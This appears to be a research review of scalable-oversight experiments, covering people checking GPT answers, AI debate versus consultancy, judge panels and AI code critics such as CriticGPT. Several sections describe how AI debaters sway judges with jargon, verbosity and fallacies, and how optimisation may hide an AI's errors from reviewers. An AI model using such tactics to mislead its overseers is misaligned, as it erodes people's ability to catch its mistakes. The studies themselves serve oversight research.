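In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Recchia and colleagues had already put the questions to GPT-3.5, and gave each participant three it had answered correctly and one it had got wrong. Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned GPT-3.5 however they liked, and then gave their probabilities again. A tutorial suggested tactics such as resetting the chat to see whether the model would contradict itself.

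Participants gave the model's answer a probability of about 0.53 before the conversation and 0.81 afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.71, but the model alone scored 0.75, so they would have done better on average by copying its answers.

Participants were still more suspicious of the model's answers when they were wrong, but they ended up believing many of the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues measured changes in confidence in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), in which a move from 90 to 95 percent counts as bigger than one from 50 to 55. The average shift towards the model's answer was 1.51 when the answer was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone starting at 50 percent would end at 82 percent after the first shift and 69 percent after the second.

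Participants got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong. In 20 of these, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer this time. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, worked out the answer by questioning the model in different ways, or both. The remaining 12 included cases where participants clicked the wrong button or learned nothing useful. Clear signs of successful checking therefore appeared in about a fifth of the 192 cases.

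Looking for contradictions worked here, but Recchia and colleagues warn that it would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

Half the participants also knew they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI that imitated their questioning became at least ten percentage points more accurate. The offer had no significant effect on their answers, but it was a poor test of whether money improves checking, because the bonus didn't depend on whether their own answers were right. Nobody earned it, although one person's unusually long conversations helped GPT-3.5 reach 84.9 percent on similar questions.

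### Reading an argument for each answer

Before the conversation, a random half of the participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. This half then moved towards the model's original answer by 1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for the other half. They were also more accurate when that answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis.

Overall, however, the arguments made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants who read them scored 73 percent, and those who didn't scored 69 percent. Only the group that didn't read them did significantly worse than the model's 75 percent, but that doesn't establish a difference between the two groups.

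The people who read both arguments also had worse Brier scores than those who didn't (0.376 versus 0.329), even though they were at least as accurate. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities people give and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the second group benefited from being more confident in a model that was usually right. If so, that group did better on a standard measure of good judgment partly by deferring to the model, and the same confidence would have worsened their scores with a model that was right only half the time.

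It would be wrong to treat this as a test of debate, since neither argument answered the other.

### Twenty minutes of online research

In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people far more opportunity to check. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. One question was which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed in a single verb, and according to GPT-4's explanation, one meant "cry" and the other "scream".

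For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and gave a second probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems, and gave a third. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Their written explanations suggest why. One person became more confident in a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another couldn't resolve a legal question and accepted the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

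Recchia and colleagues interpret the result as confirmation bias. They suggest that people who expected the AI to be right took support for any of its claims as support for its conclusion. But failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, so even a careful judge would become more confident in some wrong answers.

Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 20 percent of wrong answers and seems to do so for 5 percent of right ones. A judge who starts out 75 percent confident should rise to 78 percent after finding nothing and fall to 43 percent after finding a contradiction. Across many wrong answers, the average change in log-odds would be

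0.8 × 0.17 − 0.2 × 1.39 ≈ −0.14.

The rare large falls outweigh the frequent small rises, whatever the exact figures, provided that the evidence is informative and the judge weighs it correctly. But the participants' average log-odds on wrong answers went up, which suggests that they were misreading what they found.

Participants may also have been too cautious when they first read GPT-4's answer and then relied on its track record later, as the second quotation suggests. With only 12 wrong answers, a few questions with unusually misleading search results could also have made a large difference.

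AI judges can have a similar problem. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges that could use tools to gather their own evidence. A single false note attributed to an authority overturned up to 40 percent of a judge's correct verdicts, even though the judge had collected decisive evidence.

Half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions didn't help; the group with them scored 73 percent and the group without them 74. In the first wave of 67 people, the questions seemed to lower scores slightly (72 percent against 74). The difference disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

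The suggested questions were often poor. Experts who reviewed the 12 wrong answers thought only 39 percent of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was only 55 percent. A judge who relies on the questions also lets the model's suggestions determine what they check. One participant looked up each suggested point, found that the results matched the AI's answer, and became more confident in that answer, which was wrong.

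Recchia and colleagues revised their 2025 preprint before publishing it at the AAAI conference in March 2026. In the conference version, they treat the GPT-3.5 study as preliminary and report only its overall accuracy, so the benefit of reading both arguments when the model was wrong appears only in the preprint. They also add the participants' explanations and draw narrower conclusions, writing that the results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". That seems right, since both studies tested very simple forms of help.

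### Did earlier participants evaluate the model's arguments?

Recchia and colleagues had expected people working with a model to beat the model alone, because that had happened before. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions with four options. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a story of about 5,000 words that participants had only five minutes to consult.

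| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

Each figure for people comes from only four participants. Bowman and colleagues recruited five for each task but left out the best performer in each, who scored 84 or 89 percent without help, because they wanted to study people who knew less than the model. Participants could also learn when to trust the model because they saw the correct answer after every question, an advantage that judges of a superhuman AI would not have.

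The participants described some sensible ways of checking, such as asking about each option separately and resetting the chat in between. But in the transcripts that Recchia and colleagues reanalysed, people sent more messages before a wrong answer to an exam question (5.6 on average) than before a correct one (4.5). The gap was wider in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model (5.8 and 3.6). In the original experiment, accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages.

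Simple arithmetic shows how much people could have gained just by answering what they knew and deferring on the rest. Suppose people know a share k of the answers and guess the rest, getting a quarter of those right. To score 57.2 percent alone, they must know about 43 percent. If they answer those questions themselves and copy the model on the others, and the model is right on 57.2 percent of those too, their accuracy is

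0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76.

The participants scored 75.4 percent, so they could have made the whole gain on exam questions without evaluating a single argument. The close match doesn't prove that they did, because the model was probably worse than average on questions that people found hard. If so, the participants would have needed some other skill to make up the difference.

The strategy also becomes less useful as models improve. Its advantage over copying a model with accuracy q is k(1 − q), which is about 18 percentage points here but only 2 for a model that is right 95 percent of the time. Even the 2-point advantage assumes that the better model is wrong as often on the questions people know as on the rest.

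The results on the story questions are more encouraging. The same calculation predicts a score of about 72 percent, but participants scored 76.8 percent, and the length of a conversation was unrelated to its success. Participants said they had asked the model for quotations and then looked for them in the story. They could check its answers this way because they had the story in front of them.

### When checking beats deference

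Let q be the probability that the model is right. Suppose a judge catches a share c of its errors and wrongly rejects a share f of its correct answers. (In the previous section, f meant the share of wrong arguments that judges accepted.) With two possible answers, the accuracy formula from Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment then becomes

q(1 − f) + (1 − q)c.

The first term counts the correct answers that the judge accepts and the second the errors that the judge corrects. Someone who always defers has c = f = 0 and scores q. Checking therefore wins only if (1 − q)c is greater than qf, or

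c/f > q/(1 − q).

| Model's accuracy (q) | Ratio c/f needed | Correct answers a judge who catches half the errors can afford to reject |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 16.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

For example, a model that is right 95 percent of the time makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 answers. If a judge catches 25 of those mistakes but also rejects 25 of the 950 correct answers, the wrong rejections cancel out the benefit.

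In the GPT-3.5 study, participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, so c was 0.375. Their overall accuracy of 0.71 implies that f was about 0.18. The ratio of c to f was 2.1, which is better than guessing but below the 3 they needed to beat copying the model. Their first guesses, made before they talked to the model, would give a ratio of about 1.2 if they were equally accurate on both kinds of question. The conversations did make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

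The same judge would lower accuracy much more with a better model. At q = 0.95, these values of c and f give an accuracy of 80 percent, 15 points below deference. Judges would presumably reject fewer answers once they realised how good the model was, but its errors might also become harder to catch. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. If so, c falls as the required ratio rises.

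This doesn't mean that judges should defer. A judge who always agrees catches no errors, so the judge's verdicts give developers no information about where the model is wrong. The formula also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If missing an error costs L times as much as rejecting a correct answer, checking is worthwhile when

c/f > q/((1 − q)L).

At q = 0.95 and L = 19, the required ratio falls to 1, from 19. A reviewer could reasonably accept many false alarms when looking for dangerous behaviour, but not when marking quiz answers.

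A judge can also do well by overruling the model only when certain. On Bowman and colleagues' exam questions, a judge who answered only what they knew would have had an f of zero, and any error they caught would have been a gain. But such a judge catches no errors on the questions where people most need help.

### Why average accuracy can hide lost scrutiny

If a model is right 75 percent of the time, a judge who catches half its errors and wrongly rejects 18 percent of its correct answers is right 74 percent of the time. So is a judge who catches 5 percent of the errors and wrongly rejects 3 percent of the correct answers. The first judge checks a lot, though not very accurately, while the second hardly checks at all. If an AI label made the first judge behave like the second, average accuracy would not change.

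The freelancers without the research questions scored 74 percent too. In the longer version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues compare them with ten people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. Those ten averaged 73 percent, so the AI seems to have made almost no difference.

But the individual scores were very different. Two of the ten scored 89.6 and 87.5 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored only 50.0 and 58.3. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out scores are, was 12 points in this group and 4 points among the freelancers who saw only GPT-4's answers. If everyone had copied GPT-4, everyone would have scored 75 percent. The AI may therefore have helped weak researchers while discouraging strong ones from finding its mistakes. The group was tiny and its members were not randomly assigned, so this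 needs a proper test.

People can also do worse than the model by trusting it too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77 percent of the time. When the AI correctly contradicted people's first judgment, they switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time. When it wrongly contradicted them, they kept their own answer 80 percent of the time.

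These figures and the frequency of each kind of disagreement imply a c of about 0.45 and an f of about 0.18. The ratio of c to f is therefore 2.5, below the 3.3 they needed. Both groups rejected about 18 percent of the AI's correct answers and would have scored higher by copying it, although Berger and colleagues' participants seem stubborn and Recchia and colleagues' seem too trusting. One likely reason for this difference is that a dermatologist looking at a photograph has an opinion to defend, whereas Recchia and colleagues chose topics that participants knew almost nothing about.

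Counting how often people follow the AI isn't enough either. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, give the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. These people score 100 percent if they overrule it only when it is wrong, but 33 percent if they overrule it only when it is right. In the researchers' pilot study on loan decisions, showing people the AI's predicted profit for each choice made them follow it more, especially when it was wrong.

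Experimenters should therefore report c and f separately. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found this necessary for AI overseers too. When overseers saw detailed records of how work had been done, they did not miss more errors, but some confidently rejected more correct work. Accuracy alone would not reveal that change.

Recording what judges check also helps. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports no significant difference in how much people verified an AI's right and wrong answers when they had no information about its uncertainty. When they could see how uncertain the AI was, they reported searching the internet for 51 percent of wrong answers and 40 percent of right ones. Directing the same effort towards likely errors is one way to raise c without raising f.

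### What participants knew about the AI

Neither of Recchia and colleagues' studies tested belief in machine neutrality. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time, and in the first study they had to answer a question about this before starting. The person who chose the AI's answer because it was usually right was relying on its track record, which doesn't require believing that the AI is neutral.

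The first study's tutorial did touch on motive by describing the assistant as "trying to use what it learned to be helpful", which suggests that any mistakes would be innocent. But every participant read this, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of the statement about accuracy. The topics also gave participants little reason to suspect a motive, since few people would expect a chatbot to have a stake in Lojban grammar.

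The two opposing arguments may also have affected beliefs about neutrality. Participants who read them saw the model argue for a false answer, and the tutorial pointed out that at least one of the arguments must be flawed. They may have become less trusting because they learned something about the question, because the model seemed less competent, or because they realised that it would argue for whatever it was told to. Recchia and colleagues didn't ask participants which of these reasons applied.

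A version of the second study could separate these beliefs by telling all participants the model's accuracy and giving half of them a disclosure about its owner, like the one in the lease example. If the disclosure raised c without raising f, assumed neutrality must have been weakening people's checking.

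## Judging a debate between two AI systems

In a debate, each AI can attack what its opponent has written, unlike in the paired arguments of Recchia and colleagues' first study. A judge who trusts machines then has to decide which of the two to believe.

### Two neutral advisers who disagree

Believing that machines are neutral does not by itself favor either side in a debate between two AI systems. When the impartial adviser described earlier supports a claim, the odds that it is true are multiplied by nine, so a judge who starts at 50 percent should move to 90 percent. In a consultancy experiment, a judge who mistakes the AI for such an adviser makes the same move without justification, because the experimenters picked the AI's side at random. In a debate, the judge hears one apparently impartial adviser argue for the claim and another argue against it. The two effects cancel out, so the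 judge returns to 50 percent and has to decide on the arguments alone.

The belief that machines are neutral could do harm. An advocate picks the evidence that helps its side, whereas a reporter is supposed to include whatever matters. A judge who mistakes two AI advocates for reporters may not ask whether a quotation is accurate, or what both of them left out. A judge who checks less of the content will also be swayed more by length, fluency and a confident tone.

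Trusting both speakers equally can even make this worse. Suppose a and b measure how strong the two arguments seem, and k measures how much the judge trusts the speakers. If the judge's log-odds for the answer behind argument a are

k(a − b),

then raising k favours neither side in advance, but it magnifies any difference the judge perceives. If polished writing makes the wrong argument seem stronger by 0.5, a judge with k = 1 gives the wrong answer a probability of 62 percent, and a judge with k = 3 gives it 82 percent.

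The judge of a debate has to compare the two sides, though not necessarily their evidence, because the judge can't accept both answers. With a single consultant, a judge can accept everything the consultant writes.

Debate experiments have had mixed results since Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. According to the history by Carro and colleagues, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a story hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues found a similar benefit in 2024 with language models as debaters. That same year, Kenton and colleagues used AI judges and found that the benefit became unreliable when the debaters had no private information.

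### Judges with opposing views on covid

Judges' prior beliefs got little attention in those experiments. For their covid study, Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people in the US. Half held mainstream views, and half thought the virus was man-made and doubted vaccines and masks. The judges assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played either a single consultant or both debaters for three rounds, and judges had to write at least 50 characters of feedback in each round.

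Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. Over 448 consultancy sessions, it slipped from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

Rahman and colleagues also report separate results for consultants who argued for the right answer and those who argued for the wrong one. Combining these figures shows how often judges sided with the consultant.

| Judges | Agreed with a consultant who was right | Agreed with a consultant who was wrong | Difference |
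|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% | 71% | 15 points |
| Sceptical | 82% | 53% | 29 points |
| All | 84% | 63% | 21 points |

The judges would have been right about 50 percent of the time if they had always agreed, so they weren't simply deferring. But they would have done slightly better by keeping their first answers.

The mainstream judges were much worse than the sceptics at rejecting wrong positions. Perhaps people who trust scientific institutions also tend to trust an AI that cites sources, while people who distrust them are used to arguing back. This is a guess, because the researchers asked participants about their experience with AI tools but don't report asking whether they thought AI was impartial.

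Hearing from an opposing AI seems to have helped the mainstream judges in particular. When they started with the right answer, they gave it up in 36 percent of consultancy sessions but 13 percent of debates. Among sceptics, final accuracy was only 4.7 points higher after debates than after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. After consultancy, they did worse than if they had always reported 50 percent confidence, which would score 0.25.

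The comparison probably overstates debate's advantage over consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These more practised and careful judges might also have resisted a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. However, initial accuracy was similar in the two sets of sessions, and the selection can't easily explain why accuracy rose during the debates.

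The judges also couldn't read the sources GPT-4o cited, though they could ask about them. These came from a pool of web sources that included misinformation supporting the false version of each claim. A judge who assumed that a neutral machine would cite only reputable sources had little chance of discovering the mistake.

### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues gave each participant only one session, so nobody could improve with practice. Their 507 participants judged statements about ten technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. In one example, participants chose between the claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and the claim that it only funded research before deciding such flights weren't viable. Participants first said whether they thought humans had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, so the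 researchers could recruit similar numbers of people with true and false general beliefs.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific claim for three rounds, using up to 100 words per turn. Judges read the debate without taking part, while judges in the consultancy condition could question the consultant.

Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent in the debate condition and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent in the consultancy condition. The debate group started below chance, so if its judges had set aside their beliefs and guessed at random, accuracy would still have risen to about 50 percent, more than half of the improvement. With only 92 judges, the final 57.6 percent isn't clearly better than chance or the consultancy result.

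Who changed their minds is better evidence that the debates helped. The percentages that Carro and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of people:

| | Started right, ended wrong | Started wrong, ended right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 57 → 73 |

In debates, judges who were wrong were about three times as likely to switch as judges who were right. Random switching would have made the two equally likely, so the arguments must have given judges some help in finding the truth. In consultancy, judges switched about equally often whether they had been right or wrong, as would be expected if they followed the consultant but could not tell when it was misleading them. Consultancy judges also gained more confidence than debate judges.

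Judges who trusted the AI to be neutral would be expected to show this pattern, but other explanations fit it just as well. The judges knew little about the topics and were told not to consult outside sources. A judge who thought the consultant was biased but couldn't check its claims might have reached the same answer.

The debate judges may not even have been thinking about machines. The debate screen labeled the speakers "Debater 1" and "Debater 2" and showed which statement each would defend. Participants may have worked out that an AI had written the arguments, or learned it from the introduction to the study, but nothing on that screen would have made them think about machines. In the covid study, by contrast, judges clearly knew they were dealing with an AI.

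Debate also failed to overcome many of the judges' false beliefs. Among people who started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed, accuracy on the specific claim rose from 20.0 percent to only 44.4 percent after they read the case for the truth.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They took people who had separately judged the same debate, put them into 72 groups of three, and worked out how each group would have voted.

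The groups' majority verdicts were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy was 45.8 percent before the debate and rose to 65.3 percent after it, the best result for human judges in the study. Part of the reason is that judges were right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and deliberation experiments, they were right 61 percent of the time overall, but 75 percent of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100.

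Voting helps only if judges are usually right and don't all make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

This gives 65 percent at p = 0.6 and 35 percent at p = 0.4. Voting therefore improves accuracy when judges are usually right and reduces it when they are usually wrong.

After the debate, the groups' majority verdict was right 83 percent of the time when most members had started with a true general belief, but only 42 percent of the time when most had started with a false one. A shared belief in machine neutrality could mislead a panel in the same way.

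Talking to each other didn't make judges more accurate either. In another experiment, small groups of judges discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy had risen from 52.0 to 63.0 percent after they read the debate, and it was 62.2 percent after the discussion, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Other participants deliberated with two language models, each arguing for one of the statements. Human accuracy rose from 54.3 percent before the discussion to 57.1 percent after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers did not tell participants who or what they were talking to, so the experiment does not show whether people see an AI fellow judge as more impartial than a human one.

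In one experiment, researchers gave each AI judge a true or false general belief and had panels of these judges discuss debates. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent, partly because members who disagreed with the majority tended to give in whether or not they were right. Discussion improved the accuracy of seven-member panels made up of different models from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. These judges also had different demographic personas, so it's unclear which kind of diversity mattered.

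### Rhetorical tricks in detective debates

If judges rely on style, a debater might win by changing how it argues without finding better evidence. Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested this in an experiment published in October 2026. Their 369 judges each read one of 68 debates, based on four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Judges saw only the debate, not the story, and earned a 50-cent bonus for choosing the right side.

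In 64 of the debates, one side used one of four techniques:

- **Anchoring:** building the later arguments around the facts it had stated at the start.
- **Verbosity:** writing at greater length and adding another supporting reason.
- **Jargon:** using technical or legal-sounding language.
- **Fallacies:** relying on faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalisation.

The researchers had the culprit's accuser use each technique in some debates and the innocent suspect's accuser use it in others, so any advantage for the side using it couldn't come from that side being right more often.

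On average, the techniques shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates were 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, and the experiment can't show that one technique worked better than another.

The average comes from comparing debates in which different speakers used the techniques. Judges chose the side that spoke first 66.9 percent of the time when it used one of them, and 49.7 percent of the time when its opponent did. Half the gap is the average shift:

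(66.9 − 49.7) / 2 = 8.6.

But when neither side used a technique, judges chose the first speaker 70.8 percent of the time. At face value, the techniques did not help the first speaker but raised the second speaker's share from 29 to 50 percent. Only 72 people judged the debates without techniques, so the imbalance may well be due to chance. Still, it makes 8.6 points an unreliable estimate of what either speaker would gain.

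The researchers also selected debates that were likely to sway people. Six language models judged each manipulated debate, and the researchers generated a new version unless at least one model switched towards the manipulated side and none switched away. The result therefore overstates the effect of ordinary jargon or wordiness. It may be closer to what happens in training, where a debater also keeps whatever persuades the judge.

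The verbose side offered an extra reason, so judges who shifted toward it because of that reason weren't necessarily mistaken. Jargon and fallacies are cleaner tests of style and reasoning, but they had the smallest estimated effects.

Each debater opened by describing the case without accusing anyone, which would have looked like a neutral summary, but the researchers had chosen facts for each debater that favoured its side. A judge who thought machines had no side might well accept such a summary as complete. The openings were the same in every version of a debate, so the experiment can't show how much influence they had.

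The choice of facts mattered in a story where a guest steals a diamond necklace and her pointed heels leave marks in the carpet. The innocent suspect is a colonel with large coat pockets. Among judges who explained their verdict, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence chose the right side, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else, often the colonel's opportunity to hide the necklace. But in a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others, so telling judges to look for physical clues would be risky as general advice.

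### Did noticing the tricks help?

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether either side had seemed biased. About 30 percent of those who had read a manipulated debate correctly named the manipulated side. These 88 people had chosen that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else.

However, they were not significantly more accurate, with 52 percent right against 51. The manipulated side was telling the truth about half the time, so resisting it helped in some debates and hurt in others. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings about ChatGPT similarly made people more resistant without making them better at telling true claims from false ones.

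Noticing bias may not have caused judges to resist it. Judges who had just voted against a debater had a reason to call it the biased one, so their answers may have reflected their verdict rather than any earlier suspicion. Nearly half of those who read an unmanipulated debate reported bias, compared with 55 percent of those who read a manipulated one. Familiarity with a particular technique made no difference to how often people followed it.

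The question about bias doesn't measure belief in machine neutrality either. The researchers told judges that "bias" meant features of a debater's style or reasoning, and that arguing for one suspect didn't count. A judge could therefore give the same answer whether or not they thought the debater had a side.

In this experiment, judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, whereas Carro and colleagues found that their most confident judges were the most accurate. The detective debates may have given judges too little information. Overall accuracy was about 52 percent, but the experiment had no comparison group that judged the cases some other way, so it can't show whether the debates helped.

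Liu and colleagues also report that judges were more accurate when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63 percent) than when it spoke second (41 percent). They attribute this to speaking order, but the culprit's accuser always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two. The first two stories may just have been easier.

Carro and colleagues ran a better test of the effect of order, though only with AI judges, by presenting the same debates in both orders. Llama 3.1, a small open model, was right 83 percent of the time when the true side came first and 42 percent when it came second. Anyone who runs debates should swap the order, regardless of what the judges think of machines.

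### What the debate experiments leave untested

None of the three studies reports measuring whether judges thought the debaters were neutral, and none compared a debate labelled as AI with the same debate labelled as human. The studies did collect some information about checking.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did judges know the speakers were AI? | Yes | The debate screen did not mention it | Not reported |
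| Could judges read the original evidence? | No | No, outside sources were forbidden | No, the story was hidden |
| Record of what judges did | Written feedback in every round | Questions to the consultant, but not to debaters | Reading speed and optional explanations |

The first three links in the chain therefore remain untested for debate. Nobody has shown that these judges believed machines were neutral, that seeing an AI debater activated the belief, or that it made them check less. The studies provide more evidence on the fourth link, because they counted wrong verdicts. Judges often accepted a consultant's wrong answer, and they abandoned correct answers less often when an opposing debater was present. This supports the idea that an opponent can prevent some wrong verdicts even when judges do little checking themselves, but it doesn't show that less checking caused the wrong verdicts.

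Researchers could use the written feedback from the covid study without running a new experiment. They could count how often judges asked for a source, pointed out a contradiction or simply agreed, then check whether those who asked for evidence abandoned fewer correct answers. This would help show whether checking is related to mistakes, although it couldn't show what the judges believed about machines.

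A direct test would swap AI and human labels on the same debate and consultancy transcripts. If trust in machines is the problem, the AI label should make judges accept more of a consultant's wrong arguments but have a smaller effect on debates, where the extra trust goes to both sides. The label should also make stylistic tricks in debates more effective.

Such an experiment would have to be large. With two labels and two protocols there are four groups, and accuracy in each is uncertain by up to 0.5/√n for n judges. The difference between the label's effects in debate and consultancy is then uncertain by up to 1/√n. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference, the researchers would need

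2.8/√n = 0.1,

or about 780 judges in each group and more than 3,100 in total, if each gives one verdict. They could manage with fewer people if each judged several cases, as in the covid study.

Even a clear result could come from belief in the debaters' competence rather than their neutrality, because two debaters who seem equally expert also cancel each other out. To separate the two beliefs, the researchers could add a disclosure about the company behind both debaters, like the one in the lease example.

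## Reviewing work and red-team results beside an AI's verdict

In a debate, an opposing AI can point out what the first one got wrong. A code reviewer who sees only one AI critic's list of flaws, or a red-team adjudicator who sees only one automated grader's verdict, has no opposing AI to do this. The reviewer can err by accepting a false criticism or by taking a lack of criticism as proof that the work is sound.

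### One function, two mistakes

McAleese and colleagues give the example of a function that should open only files in a folder called "/safedir". The code works out the full path of the requested file and checks whether it starts with "/safedir". This check is too weak, because a file in a folder called "/safedir_private" would also pass. Their critic caught the problem. Suppose a different critic misses it and instead warns that users could escape the folder by requesting "/safedir/../secrets.txt", where ".." means "go up one folder".

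The warning is plausible, since this trick works on many carelessly written programs. It is false here because the code converts the request to "/secrets.txt" and then rejects it. A reviewer who accepts the warning will ask for a pointless fix. They could discover the mistake in a minute by running the function on that request.

The critic doesn't mention the real bug, so the reviewer has no test to run. To find it, someone has to think of a folder with a similar name unprompted, perhaps just after dealing with a comment that seemed to settle the question of file paths.

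How reassuring silence should be depends on how many bugs the critic catches. Let p be the chance that the code has a serious bug and r the chance that the critic would catch it. If the critic never raises false alarms, the chance of a bug after a silent review is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

If code has a 50 percent chance of containing a bug and a critic reports none, that chance falls to 9 percent if the critic catches 90 percent of bugs, but only to 37 percent if it catches 42 percent.

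### CriticGPT and false criticisms

The critic in that study was CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-4 in 2024. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI then used these rankings to train CriticGPT through reinforcement learning from human feedback. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did. For naturally occurring errors, contractors who didn't know the source of each critique preferred the model's to a human's 63 percent of the time.

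Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs, but they also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated many critiques of the same code and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + λ × number of passages criticised.

Raising λ produces longer critiques, which miss less and invent more. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training.

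Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. Their reviews contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unaided contractors. The aided contractors seem to have removed some of the false criticisms but kept others.

OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, other contractors reviewed the answer with its critique, and in 24 percent of cases they judged that the critique had identified a serious problem. Contractors who re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly bad ratings only 6 percent of the time. Some of the gap is probably because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have accepted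 false criticisms, but there was no answer key to show how many.

OpenAI later built a reviewer that could run code and read a whole project. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe when one of its comments is worth making. Let q be the chance that the comment is right, S the cost it saves if right, V the cost of checking it, and F the damage done by a false alarm. The expected benefit is positive when

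q > (V + F) / (S + F).

If checking a comment takes an hour and a false alarm wastes another, a comment that could save 20 hours is worth making at a 10 percent chance of being right, while one that could save two hours needs a 67 percent chance.

OpenAI chose to miss slightly more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. The choice is sensible, but the formula behind it leaves out what people infer when the AI reviewer makes no comment. Fewer false alarms mean more reviews without comments, and developers who have learned to trust the comments may also trust their absence. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz reports that people at OpenAI were already starting to rely on the reviewer in this way, though the company's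 data suggested the problem was still small.

People can also wrongly reject good criticism. Trębacz recalls thinking several times that a comment was mistaken, and finding only after an hour of investigation that it was right.

A human reviewer who thinks of the AI critic as an impartial outsider may also overlook who wrote the code. OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer use the same underlying model, so they could share blind spots. Developers changed their code after 46 percent of the AI reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by the AI, compared with 53 percent of its comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the AI reviewer is similarly effective on both, but these figures don't count the bugs it failed to mention.

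### Looking where the AI points

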